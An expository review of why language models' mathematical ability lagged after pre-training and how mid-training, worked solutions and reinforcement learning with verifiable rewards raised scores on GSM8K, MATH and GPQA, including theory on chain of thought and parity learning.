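# Why mathematical reasoning did not emerge from pre-training alone, and how later training improved mathematics and science

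## What pre-training teaches and how mathematical ability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train the model in stages. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The model at the end of this stage is called a base model.

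Language models became fluent well before they became good at mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested several of them on high-school competition problems and recorded accuracies between 3% and 7%. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reported 96% on problems from the same collection, for an openly documented model of moderate size that had gone through several further stages of training. Pre-training also improved in those years, so the later stages cannot account for the whole difference. Working out their share requires being precise about what pre-training optimises and what a test score measures.

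### The next-token objective

For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N and a model with parameters θ, pre-training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is near zero when that probability was high and grows as the probability falls. Every token has the same weight, 1/N. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes this uniform weighting as the practice of earlier pre-training methods and proposes training on selected tokens instead.

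The pre-training loss gives the answer to a math problem no more weight than any other token. In a worked solution of 100 tokens whose last token is the answer, giving the right answer a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99 raises the average loss by about 0.007. The same drop in the probability of the correct word at the start of a sentence, such as "so" rather than "then", raises the loss by the same amount.

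*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets out the standard result that minimising next-token loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the training data. The loss, scaled by document length, differs only by a constant that depends on the text from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal model therefore reproduces the distribution of the text, including its mistakes. If 30% of the solutions to a problem in the training data contain the same mistake, the loss is lowest when the model makes that mistake 30% of the time. Incorrect solutions are common in training data, and OpenAI said in its GPT-4 announcement that the model's data included both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

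Pre-training still rewards correct calculation, but the training signal for it is diluted. Where the text is right, a model can predict the final number well only if something in the network produces that number, and a long derivation contains many places where this applies.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes between how a model predicts tokens during training and how it does so when answering a question. During training, it predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. When answering a question, it continues from tokens it has produced. This difference matters for long solutions because an early error becomes part of the input for everything after it.

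### The stages of training

Many developers follow pre-training with mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller and better selected body of text, often rich in mathematics and code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually shorter than the first and longer than the second.

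Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, which in this case are worked solutions. It uses different text from pre-training but keeps the same objective. For example, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on solutions with the language-modelling loss used in pre-training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the objective. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and an algorithm such as GRPO adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of summing the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning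 Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective as maximising the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r], where r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the final answer and not on the wording of the response, which is nearly the opposite of next-token prediction.

Olmo 3's developers published its whole training sequence, so the stages can be compared. Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training 100 billion. A further stage extended the length of text the model could handle. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and RLVR followed. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that, for the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages that produced the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9.

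### Chain of thought and decoding

A base model treats a question as text to continue, so researchers usually place a few solved examples before the question, a technique called few-shot prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared examples that gave only the answer with examples that also wrote out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After answer-only examples, the model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On grade-school word problems, including the steps in the examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models without further training.

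Two control experiments suggest that reasoning steps improve accuracy because the answer depends on them. In one, Wei and colleagues prompted the model to write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no content. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy stayed near the baseline in both.

Writing out steps helps only if the steps are good enough. Small models in the same study wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse with them than without. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same a year earlier on harder problems, where models that wrote out a solution first scored lower than models that answered immediately. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, writing out steps can help even a fairly small model. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when trained to write steps, but only 5.2% when trained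 to give answers without them.

A model's response also depends on the decoding method, the rule for turning probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same response every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated attempts at the same problem can produce different solutions. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Near zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, while higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

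### What the tests contain

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers, with roughly 1,000 held back for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

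The scores at the start of this section are on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In an easy one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose (seven). The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour to work by hand. A student who did not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

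Many later papers report results on only 500 of the MATH test problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI study, introduced this subset when it moved 4,500 test problems into its training set to get more training data and kept 500 chosen uniformly at random for testing. It also warns of contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, because people discuss MATH problems on public websites and filters that search for matching strings miss rephrasings.

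The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder. According to the MAA, which runs it, students who excel in an earlier round get three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Integer answers make marking trivial. With only 15 questions on a paper, scores are coarse, since each question is worth nearly seven percentage points.

The usual science test is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites human baselines of 65% for specialists in the relevant field and 34% for skilled non-specialists, who spent more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access. Most reports use the Diamond subset of 198 questions, which both expert annotators answered correctly and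 most non-specialists got wrong.

All four tests score only the final answer, so a model can get full marks for a flawed argument that reaches the right number and none for a good argument with a slip in the last line. Written proofs need a human or machine grader to read the reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for such graders that uses recent olympiad problems, counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier mistake, in line with competitions where only an entirely correct solution earns full points.

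A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, can check a proof without relying on a grader's judgement. The model writes the proof in a formal language, and the software checks each inference. This works only for problems that someone has translated into that language. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) describes miniF2F as a set of 488 competition statements translated by hand into three formal languages. The software verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

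### From attempts to scores

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Researchers measure it by generating one greedy response per problem, or by sampling many responses per problem and averaging their success rates.

Majority voting samples many responses and submits the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

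Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. For each problem, draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that a random batch of k contains no success.

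Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. There are C(16, 4) = 1,820 ways to choose 4 of those attempts, and C(14, 4) = 1,001 of them contain only failures, so the estimated pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. Calculating it directly from the observed success rate, 2/16, gives 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ = 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that this second method gives estimates that are too low on average when k is above 1. The same 16 attempts give a pass@1 of 0.125 and a pass@16 of 1, and majority voting fails if any one wrong answer appears three or more times.

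A model can solve far more problems when given many attempts instead of one. Chen and colleagues' code model solved 28.8% of its programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k assumes an oracle that recognises the correct attempt, so it doesn't measure practical usefulness. It also depends on the sampling temperature. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, where variety among the samples helps.

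### Two readings of "did not emerge"

The claim that mathematical reasoning did not emerge from pre-training can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that a base model seldom answers correctly on its first attempt. The strong reading is that correct solutions are so rare among the model's possible outputs that no reasonable amount of sampling would find one. A model that succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts fits the weak reading but contradicts the strong one.

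Most published scores are for a single response, so they are evidence only about the weak reading. Even for that reading they can mislead, because a base model may fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. OpenAI said that the GPT-4 base model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Yue and colleagues tested base models without solved examples in the prompt and often got unformatted or nonsensical replies. With enough samples, they also got correct solutions to hard problems.

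Pass@k at large k is the natural test of the strong reading. One valid solution among 1,024 attempts refutes that reading for the problem, but finding none does not establish it, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt would still fail all 1,024 about 36% of the time. A claim that an ability is "practically absent" therefore needs to specify the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, and they treat 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic.

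Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. A program that picked integers from 0 to 999 at random would score about 64% on the AIME at k = 1,024, and one that picked at random among four options would score 94% on GPQA at k = 10. Large-k results on final-answer tests therefore mean little unless someone reads the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did for a sample of the hardest problems.

The two readings also imply different roles for later training. If only the weak reading holds, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may just elicit an ability the base model already had, making it reliable. If the strong reading holds, they must add something the base model lacked. Pass@1 could rise after training in either case.

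## The scaling record: base models on mathematics tests since 2021

In 2021 two research groups measured how mathematics scores rose with model size, and both concluded that larger models alone would not be enough. Models trained by next-token prediction have since passed both forecasts at a tiny fraction of the predicted size. Better training text explains much of the difference, though developers rarely disclose enough about that text to say exactly how much.

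### Two forecasts from model size

Hendrycks and colleagues recorded scores of 3% to 7% on MATH for models with quite different training. Four GPT-2 models, with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a large set of mathematics exercises and then on MATH's own training problems, and scored between 5.4% and 6.9%. GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters were given only eight problems with answers in the prompt, and scored 3.0% and 5.2%. Only the GPT-3 models were base models, and they had to answer immediately because the prompt had no room for worked solutions.

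Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size. The GPT-2 scores give the same figure. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters added 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase, so the remaining 33 points to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases. The researchers called for new algorithms instead.

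Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They based this estimate on GPT-3 models they had fine-tuned on about 7,500 worked solutions. Both forecasts are therefore pessimistic even about pre-training followed by some fine-tuning.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that extra training on mathematics let a small GPT-2 model match a GPT-3 model 130 times as large. The extra training used AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions), a corpus they built from over 100,000 Khan Academy problems with step-by-step solutions and about 5 million problems that computer-algebra scripts generated. The GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4% after training on AMPS and fine-tuning, while the GPT-3 model, fine-tuned without AMPS, scored 5.2%.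 Adding questions and answers from the website Math StackExchange did not help a slightly larger GPT-2 model, which scored 6.0% with both sources and 6.2% with AMPS alone. All these scores are close to zero, so the comparison was only a hint that the right data might help more than a bigger model.

### Minerva

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested that idea at scale. In an early case of mid-training, they continued training three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model, with next-token prediction on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. Of these, 17.5 billion came from web pages containing mathematics and 21 billion from papers on the arXiv preprint server. The researchers also mixed in a little of PaLM's original data. They removed most of the web formatting but kept the formulas intact. The resulting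 models, named Minerva, used no calculator and were not trained with reinforcement learning.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each model gave one greedy answer per problem, except in the last row.

| Model | MATH | Undergraduate science | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4 | 5.9 | 33.0 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6 | 12.9 | 52.4 |
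| PaLM 540B | 8.8 | 7.1 | 56.5 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6 | 17.6 | 58.8 |
| Minerva 540B, majority voting | 50.3 | 30.8 | 78.5 |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not run a control that continued training on ordinary text, so some of the gain may come simply from more training. Most of it probably does not, because the largest model's MATH score nearly quadrupled after only 26 billion further tokens.

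These results also show that a trend in model size predicts little once the training data changes. Extrapolating from the smallest and largest PaLM models with the 2021 method suggests that a model would need about 10¹⁹ parameters to score 40% on MATH. The same calculation for the Minerva models of those sizes gives about 2 × 10¹² (two trillion). The calculation is rough because the three Minerva models trained on different amounts of text, but those differences are too small to explain a gap of about seven orders of magnitude.

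The science column covers 272 problems that the researchers collected from MIT courses, including solid-state chemistry, special relativity and differential equations. Scores more than doubled at every size, but the best result still left more than two-thirds of the problems unsolved. On GSM8K the largest model gained only about two points without voting. Grade-school word problems contain almost no technical notation, and the model was already fairly good at them, so training on papers and formula-heavy web pages may not have helped much.

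The 62-billion-parameter Minerva model solved 27.6% of MATH problems with one greedy answer, but it reached the right final answer at least once in 256 samples on 84.5%. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning. After reading a sample of them, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model had found correct solutions to more than 68% of the problems. So in 2022, before any reinforcement learning, the model could already produce correct solutions to most MATH problems, though it often failed to do so in a single attempt.

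The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation. They took the 100 problems on which the same model's samples agreed most strongly on the right answer, searched the mathematical web pages for similar passages and read the 250 closest matches. None contained any of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and accuracy did not clearly drop.

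Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems improved PaLM significantly but did not improve Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues inferred that ordinary fine-tuning helps less when the model's earlier training text is better.

### Base models in 2026

Three papers from 2026, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, report scores for recent base models, including some from other developers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

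| Base model | Total parameters | GSM8K | MATH | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 60.5 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 92.6 | 64.5 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 671 billion | 84.4 | 60.1 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 91.2 | 62.9 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 88.1 | 82.0 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
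| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | 91.7 | 87.7 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion | 91.7 | 83.1 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

The smallest model in the table exceeds the forecast GSM8K score with less than 1/300,000 of the predicted parameters. On MATH, it scores twice the 40% that was predicted to require 10³⁵ parameters, and almost 19 points more than the largest model in the table.

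Models that score about the same on easy problems can differ widely on hard ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compares an earlier NVIDIA base model with Ling-flash-base-2.0. Both score just under 91% on GSM8K, but on the hardest of MATH's five levels NVIDIA's model scores 70.0% and Ling-flash 39.8%. The obvious explanation is a difference in training data, but this is hard to confirm because developers differ in how much they disclose. *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, describes mathematical text as a core component of a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens but does not report what fraction of the corpus is mathematical.

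Differences in how labs run the tests add noise to the scores. The two DeepSeek-V3.2 rows describe nearly the same model, but the GSM8K score is almost seven points lower in NVIDIA's tests than in DeepSeek's. The two MATH scores are within half a point of each other, so the test set-up probably does not explain the 20-point gap on MATH between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The opening of a response can affect the score far more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on the 500-problem MATH subset. It scored 42% when it generated its own opening and 78% when the researchers supplied the first two tokens (a full stop with two line breaks, then the word "Okay"). A version of the model after reinforcement learning scored 75% without these tokens. The tokens contain no mathematics,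 so the base model's 42% greatly understates how often it can solve these problems.

Post-trained models still score higher than base models. Ettinger and colleagues reported 96.2% on MATH for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports 97.1% on the 500-problem subset for an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The best base model in the table, Nemotron 3.5 Super, scores 87.7% on MATH and 81.6% on the subset, where NVIDIA averaged over sampled answers. The post-trained lead is roughly 9 points on MATH and 16 on the subset, but it compares different models, and it could not be much larger because the post-trained scores are already close to 100%.

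Post-training did not guarantee a high score either. Ettinger and colleagues measured 49.2% on MATH for OLMo 2 Instruct 32B and 51.5% for Gemma 2 27B, both post-trained. Every base model in the table scored higher than these older models, though under different test conditions.

### Worked solutions before post-training

Many developers now include problems with worked solutions in their pre-training and mid-training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the contents of one pre-training mix. Mathematics in the style of fine-tuning data makes up 4.1% of it (190.6 billion tokens, repeated five times), and mathematical web text makes up another 2.3%. With repeats included, the fine-tuning-style portion alone is about 25 times the size of Minerva's technical corpus.

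Language models write much of this material. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the mathematics that the Allen Institute for AI used in mid-training for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. About 99% of the 10.7 billion tokens were synthetic. GPT-4o and a Qwen model, both post-trained, wrote a large part of the material. The rest included the GSM8K training problems and material filtered using OpenWebMath, an open collection of mathematical web pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added long reasoning traces to mid-training to prepare the model for post-training.

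The developers of ZGCM-1 kept mathematics at close to 20% of a 600-billion-token mid-training mix. When a good problem had a solution unsuitable for training, they used stronger models to reconstruct or improve the solution. NVIDIA trained the two Nemotron 3.5 base models for a trillion tokens to match the next-token probabilities of a larger base model, so even the training objective was no longer plain text prediction.

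Mid-training on such data can raise scores quickly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model that scored 35.3% on GSM8K after 210 billion tokens of pre-training, which already included some mathematics and instruction data. After another 100 billion tokens with a heavy emphasis on mathematics and reasoning, it scored 83.3%. The second test used a chat format and no solved examples, so part of the rise may come from the format. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on the pre-training checkpoint added only 12 points.

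Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose GSM8K score jumped at the start of mid-training, declined later in that stage and recovered in post-training. Its developers suspect the model had temporarily specialised in the style of the mid-training data.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed directly that this data shapes how a base model answers. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mix and retrained the model from the same checkpoint. When responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on the MATH subset, while a model trained on the unedited mix scored 2.4%. The solutions in both mixes were equally informative, and the edit changed only the word that led the model to produce them.

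Training data also affects science scores. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on the training sets of many public tests. Adding them to a 100-billion-token continuation of training raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9%, but the average mathematics score only from 87.6% to 87.9%. The new text supplied both scientific knowledge and practice with the question format, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Stored knowledge probably matters more for GPQA than for MATH. Nemotron 3.5 Super leads the smaller Lightning by less than five points on MATH but by 32.9 points on GPQA Diamond (66.2% against 33.3%), although the two models also differ in their later training.

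A base model's score in 2026 therefore no longer shows how much mathematics a model can learn from next-token prediction on text that people wrote for one another. Minerva's scores are better evidence of that, because its technical text came from existing papers and web pages. Contamination, which researchers suspect in some Qwen models, makes the newer scores even harder to interpret. Those scores still show that a model can learn to solve most of MATH before post-training begins, if its training text contains enough worked mathematics.

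### Possible explanations for the early failures

Several things could explain why the first models scored so badly. They may have been poor at arithmetic, or ruined long solutions with a single mistake. Their training text may have contained too little mathematics, or given answers without the working.

Arithmetic was a weakness, but probably not the main one. Cobbe and colleagues found calculation errors so common that they trained their models to call a calculator. The forecast of 10¹⁶ parameters already accounts for the calculator's help. Lewkowycz and colleagues later examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved and the 8-billion-parameter one did not. The main fault in the smaller model's answers was incorrect reasoning in 82 cases and incorrect calculation in 70. In others, the model misread the question or relied on a false fact.

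Longer solutions are more likely to fail because each step can introduce an error. If each step is right 95% of the time and no error gets corrected, a solution of 8 steps succeeds 66% of the time and one of 20 steps 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that errors were compounding in this way when their largest GPT-2 model's accuracy dropped from 6.9% to 5.3% after they had it write out a solution before answering. Another of their experiments shows that compounding errors were not the only problem. They gave a GPT-2 model the entire reference solution except for the final answer, so it had no errors of its own to recover from. It still got only about 40% right, although some of those answers needed a further inference.

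Minerva's gains are also evidence that snowballing errors are not a fixed limit of next-token prediction. The model was trained on the same objective and still produced its solutions one token at a time, but better data evidently made individual steps more reliable. Final-answer scores do not measure how much more reliable the steps became, because they do not record where a solution first went wrong.

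The best-supported explanation is a shortage of mathematics in the training text. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that mathematics is a small fraction of online text, and Minerva's scores rose at every model size when technical text made up nearly all of the further training. That text had more mathematics, better-preserved formulas and more complete derivations than PaLM's original data, so the result does not show which of these properties mattered.

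The scores don't show whether the lack of worked solutions in training text was a separate cause. An answer key or news report may give a result without the working, so a model learning from it has to predict the number without intermediate steps. Fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues' largest GPT-2 model scored 6.3% after training on answers alone and 6.9% when the training included solutions, while Cobbe and colleagues found a fourfold difference between the two methods on easier problems. For base models, developers added worked solutions and increased the amount of mathematics at the same time. Separating these effects would require two training runs on the same problems, one with the working and one without.

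## Theory: what next-token prediction can compute and what it can learn

Theory offers two explanations for why worked solutions matter so much. First, a transformer that answers immediately probably cannot carry out some long calculations, whatever its parameters. Second, even when a network could compute an answer immediately, next-token prediction may need an impractical amount of data to learn parameters that do so. In that case, reinforcement learning can succeed where more pre-training fails.

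### Computing with and without written steps

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, but it can start only after the layer below it has finished. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the problem. A model with 60 layers performs 60 sequential steps whether it is adding ten numbers or ten thousand.

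*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, on the usual assumption that the precision of its arithmetic grows slowly with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

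Some simple-sounding problems probably lie outside TC⁰, but this is uncertain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One such problem is to track five cups through a long list of rearrangements and state their final order. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists others, such as deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following one-way links.

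Writing out steps lifts the limit, because the model runs all its layers for each new token, with everything written so far as input. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every rearrangement needs to make only one simple update at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

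Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of steps it takes on an input of length n. About log n steps add little. About n steps are enough to simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the cups, and about n² steps are enough to follow one-way links through a network. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

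Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks with plenty of synthetic data. Addition modulo a fixed number is in TC⁰, and even shallow networks can do it without written steps. On the other three tasks, which included composing permutations and repeated squaring, networks that answered immediately needed a great many layers or failed, while those that wrote out steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

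Voting over many short attempts does not make up for the missing steps. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the input lists the links of two separate paths in random order, and the model must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given start. If each written step can look up the neighbours of one point, an algorithm that makes fewer than about half as many look-ups as the path has links is right exactly half the time, and so is a majority vote over any number of such attempts. Limiting each step to one look-up is a simplification, but the paper also proves that voting over polynomially many chains of constant length stays near chance, assuming that TC⁰ does not contain the complexity class L.

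These results describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters. To show that transformers can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a network by hand, with slightly non-standard components, rather than training one. The limits also apply to inputs of growing length, so they do not rule out that a large network could answer a particular short competition problem immediately. They also cannot explain why Minerva outperformed PaLM, since the two models had the same architecture and both wrote out their steps, but differed in what they had learned.

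### Learning parity from mixed data

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of multiplying d numbers, each 1 or −1. This task is called parity because the product is −1 exactly when the number of −1s is odd. With the right parameters, even a shallow transformer can compute the product in a single pass. Finding those parameters by training is hard because knowing all but one of the numbers still gives only an even chance of guessing the product. Researchers believe that the number of examples a neural network needs to learn parity directly grows exponentially with d.

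Showing the working makes the task easy. The long form of a solution gives the running product after each number. For the input −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, it reads −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, followed by an end marker. Each entry is the previous one multiplied by the next input number, a step that a model learns quickly. The short form gives only the final −1 and the end marker. A fraction p of the training examples use the long form, and the rest use the short form.

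After next-token training on this mixture, a model uses each form about as often as the data do. It gets the long form right every time and guesses on the short form, so its accuracy when sampled is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · ½ = (1 + p)/2

For p = 0.25 that is 62.5%. Greedy decoding does worse, and the reason takes two steps to see.

The long form begins with x₁, the first number in the input. The short form begins with the product, which equals x₁ half the time. A model that cannot compute the product therefore assigns x₁ a probability of p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2 as the first token. This is more than a half, so greedy decoding outputs x₁.

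The text so far now fits both forms. The long form accounts for p of the probability and the short form for (1 − p)/2. Dividing each by their sum gives

P(continue) = 2p/(1 + p)  and  P(stop) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Stopping is more likely than continuing when 1 − p > 2p, that is, when p < 1/3. Greedy decoding then writes x₁, stops, and is right half the time. When p > 1/3, it writes out all the working and is always right.

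Small transformers behaved as the calculation predicts. With 50 input numbers and p = 0.25, they were still at chance under greedy decoding after nearly 13 million training examples, while with p = 0.75 they soon reached 100%. In runs with 25 numbers, the threshold was close to 1/3. The model with p = 0.25 writes a perfect solution in about a quarter of its samples, even though its greedy score of 50% is no better than guessing.

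### What reward adds

Suppose a developer samples solutions from the model and fine-tunes it on only the correct ones. This filter keeps all the long attempts but only half of the short ones, so each round doubles the odds of the long form, p/(1 − p), and raises its fraction from p to 2p/(1 + p). Starting from p = 0.01, the fraction goes to 0.020, 0.039, 0.075, 0.139, 0.244 and 0.393. It passes 1/3 in the sixth round, and greedy accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. Starting from one in a million, this would take 19 rounds.

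The model learned to compute running products in pre-training. In these rounds, the reward makes it use that method more often but teaches it nothing new about multiplication. Responses therefore get longer, from 1 token to 50 in the trials with 50 numbers. Mirtaheri and colleagues also saw responses lengthen when they applied reinforcement learning to a connectivity task, another task where extra steps add computing power.

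Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors. Their proof covers training with STaR, a procedure that samples solutions and filters them, using a reward that checks all the working. The number of rounds grows only with log((1 − p)/p), but the training needed in each round grows with 1/p, because a rare long solution must be sampled before it can pass the filter. The procedure is efficient as long as p does not shrink exponentially as d grows.

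With transformers, three reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, mostly produced the same rapid rise, even when the reward checked only the final answer. They needed enough pre-training to work reliably, because the model has to learn the long form before a reward can make it more common. At p = 0.05, all three were unreliable after 20,000 steps of pre-training and succeeded more often after 50,000. Pre-training alone sometimes learned parity eventually when the input had only 11 or 12 numbers, so the obstacle at 50 numbers is the amount of data rather than a limit of the network.

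Multiplication gave similar results. The researchers trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on a mix of two forms of example. A fraction p were in a long form that showed the working of the school method, and the rest were in a short form without it. With p at 0.1 or 0.25, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, though in some runs the accuracy of sampled answers jumped to about p. Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy quickly, in some cases from about 0% to 100%. The threshold for p here was near 1/2, probably because the two forms differ from the first token, so greedy decoding follows the more common one. With seven-digit numbers and p = 0.1, no run learned the long form during pre-training, and reinforcement learning failed too.

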